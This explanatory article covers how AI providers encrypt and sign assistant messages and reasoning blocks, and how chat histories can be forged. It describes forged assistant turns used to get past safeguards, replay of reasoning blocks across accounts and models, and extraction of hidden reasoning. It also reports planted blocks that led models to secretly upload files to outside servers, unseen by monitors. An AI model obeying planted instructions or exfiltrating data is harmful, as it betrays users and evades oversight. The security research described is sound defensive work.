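# Cryptographic signing and server-side storage of assistant messages and reasoning

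## How chat histories are sent and how they can be forged

A large language model keeps no memory of a conversation between responses, so software outside the model stores the messages and sends them again for each new response. In many applications, that software belongs to a customer of the AI provider, so the customer controls what the model receives as its own earlier words. Providers limit this control in two ways. They encrypt part of the model's output and attach a cryptographic tag so that their servers can recognise it when the customer sends it back, or they store the conversation on their own servers and give the customer an identifier for it.

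Providers encrypted reasoning mainly to hide it, rather than to prevent forged histories. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) write in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the large providers conceal their models' step-by-step reasoning to protect intellectual property and limit leaks. In its help page *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic cites distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another, as the reason for a check it introduced in 2026. How well such measures protect a model against text falsely attributed to it depends a good deal on who can insert that text.

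### A conversation over a stateless API

A developer's program, the client, uses an application programming interface (API) to send requests to the provider's servers and receive the model's answers. In a stateless API, the server keeps nothing between requests, so the client resends the whole conversation every time. Anthropic's main interface works this way by default, according to Anthropic's *Create a Message*. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes each text request as independent and stateless, although OpenAI offers stored conversations too.

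Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot over such an interface. A customer asks where parcel 1182 is. The client sends the provider a system prompt (the shop's standing instructions, one of which forbids refunds above 50 euros), a description of the tools the model may call, and the customer's question as a single message with the role "user". The model has no access to the shop's database, so it returns a tool call, a structured request that the client run the shop's lookup function on the number 1182. The client runs the function and sends a second request, which repeats everything in the first and adds two messages, the model's tool call, with the role "assistant", and the result of the lookup. The model answers that the parcel arrives on Friday.

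The customer then asks for 400 euros back because of the delay. The client resends all the earlier messages, with the Friday answer and the new question at the end, and the model declines the refund. By the customer's third question, the request holds seven messages, three of which (the tool call and the two answers) have the role "assistant". The model generated all three, but the server did not keep them, so the model reads the client's copy.

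Most interfaces have a separate "tool" role for results such as the parcel lookup, while Anthropic's places them inside a user message. Repeating earlier messages in each request adds to the number of tokens billed (a token is a word or a piece of one). In an example from Anthropic's *Working with messages*, a greeting to Claude takes 12 input tokens and the reply takes 6. The follow-up request, which repeats both and adds one question, takes 30.

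Before the model processes the list of messages, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run openly available models, explains that a template copies the text of each message into the sequence and surrounds it with control tokens, which mark where the message begins or ends and which role it has. At the end, the template usually adds a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there as it would continue any other text. The markers vary by model, and even two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones. OpenAI publishes a library, Harmony, that does the conversion for its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download. In any format, the marker reflects the role field in the request, which the client filled in, and the sequence contains no record of who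 wrote the text after the marker.

If the last message in the list is an unfinished assistant message, the model continues it from where it stops. Developers call this prefill and use it to steer the form of an answer. For example, they can supply the opening bracket of a multiple-choice reply so that the model only has to add the letter. Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that end this way, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Requests still routinely include complete assistant messages earlier in the list.

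Newer models also generate reasoning before they answer. The API returns it in a reasoning block, which Anthropic calls a thinking block and OpenAI a reasoning item. The client may get a readable summary, but the full text is encrypted, and the client should send it back unchanged. Sending it back matters most during tool use, because a model that pauses for the parcel lookup needs its earlier reasoning to finish the response. An assistant turn can contain visible text, tool calls and reasoning. In Anthropic's sample responses, the reasoning has an encrypted field, while the text and tool call beside it are plain fields that any client can edit.

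### Why a false assistant turn matters

In the shop example, someone could edit the client's copy of the history to change the model's refusal of the 400-euro refund into an approval, then ask the chatbot in the next user message to pay it. The system prompt still forbids the payment, but the model now reads a conversation in which it has already agreed, so the request looks like a follow-up to a settled decision.

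According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a user label marks text as external and possibly hostile, an assistant label marks it as the model's own output, to trust and continue, and a reasoning label marks conclusions on which the model should act. A forger who can write under the assistant label can therefore give text a trusted status that user messages lack.

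The same paper suggests that when a passage's style conflicts with its role label, the style has more influence on which role the model assigns to it. Ye and colleagues built classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical web text inside different role tags, so that only the tags varied. Then they tested a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of model reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when user tags enclosed the entire conversation. That case study used one model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers found a similar pattern for user-style text in other models.

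Their attacks arrived through user messages and tool results, so the text imitated the model's style but was labeled as coming from elsewhere. A fabricated assistant turn avoids this mismatch because it is labeled as the model's own, and a careful forger can match the style too. Even a perfect check on assistant turns would miss some imitation, because a forger can put reasoning-like text in a user message without falsifying the label.

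### Who can insert one

Developers can forge a chat history most easily, because their own programs write the requests. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns need not come from Claude and that they may use "synthetic assistant messages", which have ordinary uses. A developer can also use them to try to talk a model out of its safeguards or extract its hidden reasoning, and in that case only the provider could object.

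An end user normally controls only the text of user messages, but a careless application can let them change other parts of the chat history. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that add AI chatbots to websites and found them on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024. Three of the plugins keep the conversation through an open connection. The other 14 use separate web requests, so they have to store the history somewhere, and 8 of them leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message. None of the 8 checks the returned history, so a visitor can rewrite the chatbot's earlier answers before the plugin forwards them to the model. In 7 of the 8, the visitor can also add system messages. About 8,000 websites used these 8 plugins.

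Here the developer is the victim, and the provider sees only a well-formed request from a paying customer. The site owner may not notice the attack either, because the plugins' dashboards gave no sign of forged messages. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, the most widely used plugin fixed it, while the second most widely used remained vulnerable but began to log a warning. A developer can fix the flaw without the provider's help by keeping the history on the site's own server and accepting only the newest user message from the browser.

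The third possible forger is someone who publishes an altered transcript, which requires no access to the victim's software. People share transcripts of long runs by AI agents (models that work through a task in a loop, with tools), and others resume those runs to save the cost of starting over. Anyone who resumes a run from an altered transcript sends a forged history in good faith, from a legitimate account. They might notice a strange sentence in the visible text, but nobody outside the provider can read an encrypted reasoning block. Panfilov and colleagues planted a block with a hidden instruction near the end of a long research transcript. When they resumed the run, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the instruction and uploaded a file to an outside server after every change. After they disclosed the problem, they could no longer launch the attack.

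*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) treats stored history as infrastructure that an attacker may rewrite through a compromised database, a middleware layer or memory shared by several agents. Such an attacker can change the request as freely as the developer can, without the developer knowing.

### Hashes, tags and keys

The defences use a few standard tools, including hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a quite different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct two inputs that share a hash. A developer who keeps hashes of old messages in a safe place can therefore detect later edits. In tests by Giovanny and colleagues, verifying stored history caught all 126 alterations for each model, with no false alarms.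 But computing a hash requires no secret, so a forger who can replace both the message and its hash can compute a new hash that matches the forged message.

A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. Suppose the provider holds a key K and computes

tag = MAC(K, message).

Suppose the server sends the client the sentence "Parcel 1182 arrives Friday" with the tag 7c41 (invented, and much shorter than a real tag). The client changes "Friday" to "Monday" and returns the sentence with the old tag. The server recomputes the tag for the altered sentence, gets e09b instead of 7c41, and rejects the message. The client could not have computed e09b itself because it doesn't have the secret key K.

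Only someone who holds K can check such a tag. With a public-key signature, the provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A user can therefore use a public-key signature to prove to a journalist or a court that a model produced certain words, whereas with a MAC the user would need the provider to confirm it. Anthropic calls the encrypted field in its reasoning blocks a "signature", but the cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), tested the field and found no sign of an actual signature in it.

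He found what looked like authenticated encryption, which hides data and attaches a tag so that decryption fails if anyone changes the hidden data. The tag can also cover readable information, called associated data, such as an account number or model name. A client could then read the account number, but changing it would make decryption fail.

None of this stops a replay, in which someone sends a genuine, unaltered block where it doesn't belong. Take the parcel sentence with its correct tag from conversation 501 and paste both into conversation 502. The key is the same and so is the sentence, so the server computes 7c41 again and accepts. The remedy is to include the setting in the computation:

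tag = MAC(K, conversation, message).

A server that checks the sentence in conversation 502 now gets a different result and rejects it. But over a stateless API, the server can identify the conversation only from what the client sends, and a client that can copy a sentence can also copy the number 501. The server needs a fact about the setting that the client can't choose freely. One is the account, because the client must log in. Another is the content of the earlier messages, which the server can hash itself.

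### Origin, integrity and context

These checks concern origin (whether the provider's system produced the material), integrity (whether anyone has altered it since) and context (whether it belongs at this point in this conversation). A MAC tests origin and integrity in a single comparison, so a failed result doesn't show whether a sentence was invented or edited. Context has to be handled separately.

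| What the client sends in conversation 502 | Property that fails | Tag covers only the sentence | Tag also covers the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented sentence with a guessed tag | Origin | Server rejects | Server rejects |
| The provider's sentence, with "Friday" changed to "Monday" | Integrity | Server rejects | Server rejects |
| The provider's exact sentence and tag from conversation 501 | Context | Server accepts | Server rejects |
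| An invented sentence with no tag, in a field that needs none | Origin | No check | No check |

The bottom row covers the ordinary visible text of an assistant message, which is easy to overlook when a provider advertises signed or encrypted output.

A related field separates the failures in much the same way. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) concerns signed descriptions of the tools a model may use, and it bounds an attacker's chance of success by a sum:

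P(attack) ≤ P(forge) + P(replay) + P(tamper).

The terms for forgery and tampering shrink exponentially as the security parameters grow. The replay term depends instead on the freshness window, the period during which the system still accepts an old description. Designers choose the length of this window, and longer keys do not reduce the replay term.

In May 2026 Green reported experiments on OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning blocks. Any tampering with a block's protected data produced an error, but both providers accepted unaltered old blocks out of order, in new sessions and from a different account. The providers checked a block's origin and integrity, but not whether it belonged in that conversation. The planted block in the shared research transcript exploited the same gap. The researchers had prompted an Anthropic model to reason about their instruction, and they used the resulting block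 unaltered. A tag can certify where text came from, but not that the text is true or that the model produced it for an innocent purpose.

Anthropic now also checks, for its newest models, that a reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages as when the model generated it. This check applies to all accounts on some of these models and only to newer accounts on others.

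## How encrypted reasoning blocks are made and checked

The server sends a reasoning block to the client and the client sends it back whenever a model pauses to use a tool, as in the parcel lookup. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows developers a similar exchange involving a question about the weather in Paris.

### One block in a tool-use loop

The client's first request contains the question and a description of a tool, `get_weather`, that takes the name of a city. Claude reasons about the request and ends its output with a call to the tool for Paris. Anthropic bills the full length of the reasoning as output, whether or not the client sees any of it.

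The server encrypts the full reasoning and puts the result in a field named `signature`. Another field, `thinking`, either holds a readable summary written by a different model or is empty. The client receives this reasoning block followed by a tool call, which contains an identifier, the tool's name and the city in plain text. In a streamed response, where the client receives the output piece by piece, the signature arrives at the end of the block.

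To the client, the signature is a long string of random-looking characters, and Anthropic tells developers not to interpret it. The client saves the string, looks up the temperature (88 degrees Fahrenheit) and sends a second request with three messages. The first repeats the question. The second is the assistant message exactly as it arrived, including the reasoning block and the tool call. The third gives the temperature and the identifier of the call it answers.

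The server then verifies the signature, decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt, and Claude answers that it is 88°F (31°C) in Paris. If Claude reasons about the temperature first, the response opens with a new block and a new signature. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls can produce dozens of blocks, and the client has to return them all until the turn ends.

The provider could avoid this round trip by keeping the reasoning on its own servers. But some customers use zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and responses, and others prefer to manage the conversation themselves. Green explains in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* that encryption lets the client carry the reasoning without being able to read or change it. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted string to a "save state" from which the model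 resumes after the tool call.

The signature covers the reasoning but not the temperature, which the client reports. If the client sends 30 degrees instead of 88, the server has nothing to compare the number with, and Claude continues from the wrong temperature.

Claude Opus models from 4.5 on and Sonnet models from 4.6 on keep the reasoning blocks from all earlier turns in the prompt by default. For older versions, the API accepts these blocks but leaves them out of the prompt. GPT-5.6 also reads reasoning from earlier turns by default, whereas previous OpenAI models read only the current turn's. If someone plants a block in an early turn, it can therefore influence the newer models for the rest of the conversation, whereas it would have stopped affecting the older ones when that turn ended.

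### The providers' formats and rules

OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (the developer of the Grok models, formerly xAI) also give encrypted reasoning to the client. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Google's *Thought signatures* and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describe different rules for what the client must return and what the server checks. A 400 error means the server has rejected the whole request as invalid.

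| Provider | What the API returns | When the client must return it | What the server checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `signature` in a thinking block, or `data` in a `redacted_thinking` block | With tool results, during the current turn | Blocks are genuine and unaltered, and those in the latest assistant message have their original sequence | Error 400 |
| OpenAI | `encrypted_content` in a reasoning item | With the tool call and its output | The content passes verification | Error `invalid_encrypted_content` |
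| Google (Gemini 3) | `thoughtSignature` on a tool call, or on the last part of an answer without one | With the first tool call in each step of the current turn | The signature is present in its place | Error 400 |
| SpaceXSI | `encrypted_content` in a reasoning item | Advised, so that the model keeps its reasoning | No details in *Reasoning* | No details in *Reasoning* |

Anthropic recommends sending reasoning back even where it does not require this. Outside tool use, a client may omit old reasoning blocks, but not one between two blocks it keeps. Editing a thinking block's readable text causes a "cannot be modified" error, and shortening, altering or emptying its signature causes an "Invalid signature" error. On the newest models, an unaltered block can also fail because something earlier in the conversation has changed.

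The `redacted_thinking` blocks contain only encrypted reasoning, which Anthropic withholds for safety reasons. A developer can easily drop these blocks by accident by writing code that keeps only blocks of the type "thinking", and the next request in the tool loop then fails.

A stateless server has no copy of the original message, so it presumably detects a missing block from information in the blocks that remain. A client that removes all the reasoning leaves no such information. Anthropic suggests removing it all as one way to fix a request that fails because the history has changed. On older models with the manual reasoning setting, the latest assistant turn must begin with a reasoning block, but the adaptive setting that replaced it has no such rule. The server can therefore reject a bad block but cannot require an assistant turn to have one.

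Anthropic has also begun using the format for text meant for people to read. Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching an agent work. Each update arrives in a thinking block with its own signature. The person can read a summary, and the model gets the full update when the client returns the block. The client cannot rewrite the full update the way it could rewrite an ordinary answer.

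OpenAI returns `encrypted_content` whenever it does not store the response. Developers once had to request the field, but the API now includes it by default. In the OpenAI forum post *About returnining 'reasoning item' when using function calling with reasoning models*, a developer reported an error about a tool call that lacked its required reasoning item. The developer had to return the item manually even when passing the previous response's ID, which should have made this unnecessary.

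An item that fails verification produces a different error. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Incident Report*, trace a series of these errors at LiteLLM, whose software balances load by spreading a customer's requests over several accounts. The software sent a first request to one account and the follow-up to another, and the server rejected the reasoning item because its organisation number did not match. They concluded that each organisation has its own encryption key, but the error message would also fit a single shared key, with the organisation number stored inside the item for the server to compare.

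That incident happened in February 2026, three months before Green got OpenAI to accept blocks from a different account, so OpenAI evidently did not apply the organisation check in every case. LiteLLM's example involved servers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the rules may have differed. OpenAI's current guide describes a milder way of handling some mismatches. The API removes the item from the prompt, gives the reason in its response and lets the request continue.

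None of these checks apply to ordinary assistant messages in OpenAI's interface. OpenAI's *WebSocket events* describes these messages only as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

### Gemini's rule for the current turn

Google attaches its thought signature to another part of the response instead of returning a separate block. If Gemini makes several tool calls at once, only the first has a signature. In an answer without tool calls, the signature comes with the last part. Developers who stream the output can miss it because the text in that part may be empty.

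On Gemini 3 models, the API strictly validates only the tool calls in the current turn. The turn begins at the latest user message with ordinary content, such as text. Tool results also arrive in messages with the user role, but they do not start a new turn.

In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and book a taxi if the flight is late. Gemini calls the flight tool, and the response includes signature A. The client sends back the call with its signature and the result, "delayed". Gemini then calls the taxi tool, and this response includes signature B. The client's third request must contain both signatures, each on the call where it first appeared. If one is missing, the API rejects the request with an error that identifies the call. When the user sends another message, a new turn begins and the API no longer validates either signature.

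For answers without tool calls, Google only recommends returning the signature and warns that performance may suffer without it. The strict rule therefore applies only while a tool loop is running, so a client could add an invented tool call to an earlier turn without a signature. Google also documents a way to skip validation for tool calls that Gemini did not make.

Google's published rules focus on whether a signature is present and in the right place. Google describes in detail only the error for a missing signature, so developers can learn little from the guide about how the server treats an altered one. Google calls the signatures encrypted representations of the model's thought process, which suggests that an altered one would at least fail to decrypt.

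### Grok's encrypted reasoning

SpaceXSI's interface is similar to OpenAI's and uses the same field name. An older guide, xAI's *Generate Text*, tells developers to request the encrypted reasoning explicitly. In its sample request, the reasoning item appears next to an ordinary plain-text assistant message, much as in the other providers' formats.

With Grok 4.7, the API returns the encrypted field in every response, along with the encrypted results of any tools that ran on SpaceXSI's servers. A provider that runs a tool itself has the true result and can protect it in the same way as the reasoning. It could not do this for the Paris temperature, because the client supplied that value. SpaceXSI may also store the reasoning on its own servers, so programs that ignore the field continue to work. Its Chat Completions interface has no field for encrypted reasoning.

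### How Anthropic's signature field changed

Anthropic named its field when the reasoning beside it was still readable. *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), a guide that Anthropic first published in February 2025, presents visible reasoning as a way to see how Claude chooses tools and interprets their results. The model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned its full reasoning as text, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that also sells access to Claude.

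The block contained the reasoning text and a signature, which the server used to verify that Claude had generated the block. The client could edit the reasoning it held, so the server had to detect changes before giving the text back to the model. Anthropic used encryption more narrowly, for the passages it withheld in `redacted_thinking` blocks.

With Claude 4, Anthropic began to return only a summary in the readable `thinking` field and moved the full reasoning, encrypted, into the `signature` field. This made the signatures much longer, but the structure of the response changed little. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* and its current guide both show the same two fields, and the sample signatures begin with the same characters. A program that stored each block and returned it could keep working as before.

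The readable text thus no longer determines what the model receives. On many recent models, the `thinking` field is empty by default. If a client fills it with invented reasoning and returns the block, the server ignores the added text and decrypts the signature as usual.

If a forger in the shop example wrote in the empty field that a manager had approved the 400-euro refund, the model would never receive that sentence. The forger could still get it to the model by putting it in the ordinary text of the assistant message.

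### What the encrypted strings seem to contain

Providers publish no specification of these strings, so outsiders can only infer their structure. Green examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats in May 2026, after he set up an AI agent and received an error about a signature in a reasoning block. He spent about twenty hours on the project and published his results on 29 May in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*.

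He suspected authenticated encryption for two main reasons. First, the strings grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, as an encrypted copy would, whereas MACs and the common types of public-key signature stay the same length however long the message is. Second, any tampering caused an error, which encryption without a tag would not guarantee.

For OpenAI, Green's diagram assumes a format based on Fernet, and he calls the diagram partly a guess. Fernet is a public standard for encrypted tokens. It uses a cipher, AES, to hide the text and a type of MAC, HMAC, to detect changes:

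C = AES(K₁, IV, text)

tag = HMAC(K₂, version, time, IV, C)

K₁ and K₂ are secret keys. IV, the initialisation vector, is a random value that makes the same text encrypt differently each time. The token contains the version number, the time of creation, the IV, the encrypted text C and the tag. The tag covers the other four parts, so a client cannot change any of them, even the time of creation, without detection.

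Fernet has no field for associated data, so a provider that wanted to tie a token to an account could encrypt the account number with the rest of the message and check it after decryption. The organisation number in LiteLLM's error message is consistent with this design, but also with other formats, so it is only weak evidence for Green's guess.

Anthropic's strings have more parts, and Green considers the design far too complicated. He could not alter any of the opaque fields or swap them for fields from another block, but he could change the other fields without causing an error. He bases his conclusion that the "signature" is not really a signature on tests of a 64-byte field. Some common public-key signatures are also 64 bytes long.

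The IVs in Anthropic's blocks are 12 bytes long. Green thinks this suggests GCM or ChaCha, two widely used approaches to authenticated encryption, and adds that 12 bytes is probably a bit short. The usual concern with short IVs is that they might repeat. If a server encrypts two texts with the same key and IV, an attacker who has both results can learn something about the texts and may be able to forge tags.

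If n blocks use random 12-byte IVs, the chance that at least two share one is about n²/2⁹⁷, as long as that chance is small. After a trillion blocks under one key, it is about 1 in 160,000, and after ten trillion about 1 in 1,600. A provider can reduce the risk by changing its keys or by deriving a fresh key for each block. Green suspects that the providers use a single key for everyone and seldom change it, but he could not observe the keys directly.

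According to Anthropic's documentation, signatures from most Claude models work across several platforms, including Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, so the servers on these platforms must share keys or have a common way of checking blocks. Blocks from some of the newest models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. These restrictions, and OpenAI's newer ones, may have required changes to the formats that Green examined in May.

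### What length and response time still reveal

Encryption hides the content of a text but usually not its length. If OpenAI uses Fernet without compressing the reasoning or adding extra padding, 1,000 bytes of reasoning become a string of 1,420 characters, and 3,000 bytes become 4,088. Anyone who holds the string can then estimate how much the model reasoned. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, since customers pay for them.

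Green tested whether this information could expose a secret. He put one byte (eight bits) in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then gave the model tasks whose difficulty depended on a bit of the secret, though the visible answer was the same either way. The model's answers did not reveal the secret, but it reasoned much longer when the bit was 1. In 80 trials, ten for each bit, the amount of reasoning indicated the bit's value. Response time gave a very similar signal, and a visitor to an ordinary chatbot can measure it without seeing an encrypted block.

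The experiment was deliberately artificial, and Green had planted the secret himself. When he tried to recover the providers' own hidden instructions through their APIs, he concluded that there were none, and the models invented plausible ones when he pressed them. The leak reveals something about a block's content but nothing about the keys, so it does not help anyone forge a block. Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in his findings. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that.

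A provider could make all its blocks the same size and stop reporting token counts, but the response time would still leak information. Green does not think changes to the encryption can solve the problem, because the leak comes from letting a model reason about a secret at all. His best suggestion is that models apply a policy before they start to reason, but he notes that applying a policy often requires reasoning too.

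## Reuse of valid reasoning blocks in other conversations

An unaltered reasoning block from the provider's system can still mislead the model that reads it, because reasoning that was correct in one conversation can be false in another.

In the shop example, a forger could open an account with the same provider and write a conversation in which a manager approves a 400-euro refund. The model reasons that the manager has agreed and that it should make the payment. The forger then copies the block containing this reasoning into the shop's chat history, just after a customer requests a refund. If the provider uses one key for all its customers and the tag covers only the block, the server accepts the tag and decrypts the block. The model then reads its own reasoning about an approval that the shop never gave.

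The forger still needs a way to write to the shop's conversation history, such as the access that poorly secured chatbot plugins give website visitors. The forger also cannot freely choose the block's words, because a model has to generate them first.

### How far a block can travel

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish reuse across sessions (separate conversations), across accounts and across models. Each can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one.

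| Where the server accepts the block | Honest use | What it permits an attacker to do |
|---|---|---|
| Another conversation | Editing or shortening a long history | Insert genuine reasoning into a history where it never occurred |
| Another account | Resuming a run that someone else has shared | Exploit blocks in other people's transcripts, or plant a block in a transcript that others will resume |
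| Another model from the same provider | Switching to a cheaper model partway through a task | Give a well-guarded model's reasoning to a poorly guarded one |

Reuse across conversations is enough to let a customer fabricate history, for example by copying reasoning in which the model decided to comply into a conversation about something harmful. If blocks also work across accounts, a customer can take blocks from other people's transcripts or hide blocks in them. If blocks work across models too, the secrecy of the reasoning from a provider's best model depends on the weakest model that can read it.

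In July 2026, the six Gemini models that Panfilov and colleagues compared could all read one another's blocks, though at least one of them did not use blocks from the older Gemini 2.5 series. OpenAI's newest models could read blocks from older ones, but the older models could not always read theirs. Anthropic's models could mostly read one another's blocks, but only Claude Fable 5 could read blocks from Claude Fable 5.

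### Green's replay tests

In May 2026, Green got OpenAI and Anthropic to accept old reasoning blocks in new conversations and other accounts. The absence of an error suggested that the server had decrypted the block, but did not show whether the model had used it. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports that most replays had no visible effect on the answer. In one test, however, a model reasoned about a social security number, and Green moved the block to a new conversation in a different account. The same number appeared in the answer, although no one had asked for it in the new conversation.

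This showed that a replayed block could affect a model's output, but Green could not use the effect to read hidden reasoning reliably. He asked models to think about a secret without revealing it, then replayed the resulting blocks in conversations where he encouraged the models to disclose everything. The models mostly followed the original instruction. He suspected that a different request would work and published his results partly so that someone else could look for one.

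Green suspected that each provider used a single global key because blocks could be replayed between accounts. He pointed out that such a key might matter to customers with zero data retention. The provider may delete their conversations, but the blocks these customers keep would be encrypted under the same key as everyone else's. Anyone who had that key could read any block they obtained.

Panfilov and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their own experiments. The evidence is good but indirect. They note that a block's readable header can include a key number, so a server could in principle hold many keys and use the one identified in the header. Blocks would then work in other accounts just as they would with a single key. In either case, the server did not check that the account sending a block was the one that had received it, which is enough for an attacker to reuse blocks across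 accounts.

Green reported the replays and the leak through reasoning length to both companies' bug bounty programs. OpenAI could not reproduce his findings. Anthropic saw no security implications in them but said it might add a warning for application developers to its documentation. (Panfilov and colleagues later attributed Anthropic's view to both companies, but Green attributes it only to Anthropic.) Green called Anthropic's decision reasonable, except for its trust in application developers, but still urged both companies to stop blocks from working in other conversations and accounts. He admitted he could not say exactly what harm would follow if they didn't.

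### Recovering the hidden reasoning

Within about two months, Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated a serious harm by recovering encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The attacker can be an ordinary API customer with no access to the provider's servers or the model's parameters, and doesn't need to break the encryption, because the server decrypts a block for any model that accepts it. Providers had trained their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, but some of their cheaper models could more easily be prompted to reveal it, so the researchers used those.

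To measure how much text they recovered, Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. They compared the length of the recovered text with the length of the original, using the token counts that providers report. They reported a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length.

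The researchers had no original text to compare with their results, so the matching lengths do not prove that the words matched. But a model that was inventing or summarising would be unlikely to match the length so closely on most of the 120 problems. The content of other recovered blocks is further evidence. In one set of public test runs, AI agents did online tasks for a fictional person whose details the test's designers had published. The researchers recovered the person's name and email address from the reasoning of both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and a password or session token from Claude's.

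Recovered reasoning is valuable for distillation because it contains the steps a model took to reach its answer. Even a rough reconstruction helps. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), who used GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries to generate an approximation of its reasoning. When they trained a small open model on the result, its score on a mathematics test rose to 76.0%, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

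Panfilov and colleagues recovered what appears to be the reasoning itself, at an estimated cost of $720 for 10,000 long blocks. Someone who took the blocks from public transcripts would not have to pay for the original reasoning. The provider would be unlikely to notice the extraction if it looked for suspicious requests only among those sent to its strongest models.

The researchers also looked for signs that other developers had trained on such reasoning. They gave Kimi K3, an open model, the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on 30 questions and let it continue. On 29 of them, the wording of its visible answers became more like Claude's, whereas another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable change. The researchers call this result suggestive but say it cannot establish distillation.

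Reasoning can also contain material that a provider would not allow in an answer. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about why certain cars are easy to steal. Its answer gave only advice for manufacturers, but the recovered reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. A filter that examined only the visible answer would not have flagged it.

### Private data in public transcripts

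Developers often publish transcripts of their agents' work so that others can reproduce or study it, and many leave the encrypted blocks in. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face. They recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks, 237,209 from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models.

They found private information in 1,028 blocks (0.3%). A session can contain many blocks, so the share of sessions with at least one leak was higher, at 4.9% (328 sessions).

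Both rates are approximate because language models sorted the blocks. A first pass flagged 27,165 blocks, including many with harmless placeholders. A second, stricter pass judged 6,950 of the flagged blocks and confirmed 1,028. The true number could be higher if some of the remaining blocks also contained private data. It could also be lower, because the researchers told the second model to count doubtful cases as real. The rates also include benchmark runs (standardised tests of agents), where the personal details are often fictional.

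After removing duplicates and benchmark runs, the researchers had 704 items from real users. They then checked whether each item also appeared in the visible part of the session.

| Type of information | Distinct items | Absent from the visible chat |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, such as names and addresses | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials, such as passwords and API keys | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers, such as file paths and web addresses | 351 | 30 |
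| Other | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 704 | 64 |

Of the 704 items, 279 are file and repository paths, many of which are probably of little use to a thief. The credentials are more serious and include 62 API keys, which can let a stranger use a service at the owner's expense. Eleven of these keys appeared only in the hidden reasoning.

The researchers suggest that the model may have drawn the 64 items absent from the visible chat from a memory of earlier sessions, or that the user may have deleted them from the readable text before publishing it. Attempts to clean up a transcript could themselves cause a leak. When a user asked an agent to remove private data, the model often listed the data in its reasoning first, and the list remained in the encrypted block after the visible copy was gone.

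Users could not check for this because they could not read the blocks. In its guide *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic now tells developers that when they remove a secret from a conversation, they should also remove every reasoning block after its first appearance.

### Instructions hidden in a block

Panfilov and colleagues also used replay to insert content into a conversation. Besides the long research transcript in which Claude uploaded a file after every change, they tested a simpler case with OpenAI models. They had one model reason about an instruction to copy every presentation to an outside server, then placed the resulting reasoning block in an unrelated conversation and asked a second model for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the outside server.

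The user had never asked for an upload, and the readable history contained no instruction to make one. The second model followed the planted instruction as if it were a conclusion it had already reached, which Ye and colleagues' account of role labels would predict.

Because the instruction was hidden, a monitor that searched the conversation for malicious instructions would have missed the attack. Someone who read the finished script carefully could still have found the upload, and a monitor that checked an agent's actions could have noticed the transfers to an unfamiliar server. The two cases show that such an attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

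### How the providers responded

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026 and disclosed their findings to the providers before publication. This time, every provider acknowledged the report. By August, the attacks no longer worked against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers attribute this largely to stricter checks on reasoning blocks, such as including information about the conversation in the data that the tag protects.

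Anthropic has since acknowledged, in its help page on preserved thinking, that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation before a reasoning block. One reason it gives for tying some models' blocks to an account is that shared or leaked transcripts could expose private information.

The providers have closed the routes that the researchers used, but some reuse remains possible. According to Anthropic, every Claude model can still read blocks from Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families, and its account restriction covers only some newer models. Anthropic must therefore protect the older blocks partly by other means. It mentions classifiers that detect distillation, and limits on transferring reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones.

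The researchers also proposed that providers retire their old keys, which would make the blocks already in public transcripts permanently unreadable. This would not help users whose blocks someone had already decoded. Panfilov and colleagues advise users to treat any sensitive information in the reasoning of a shared transcript as breached, which means replacing any exposed passwords or API keys.

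## Tying a reasoning block to its conversation, model and account

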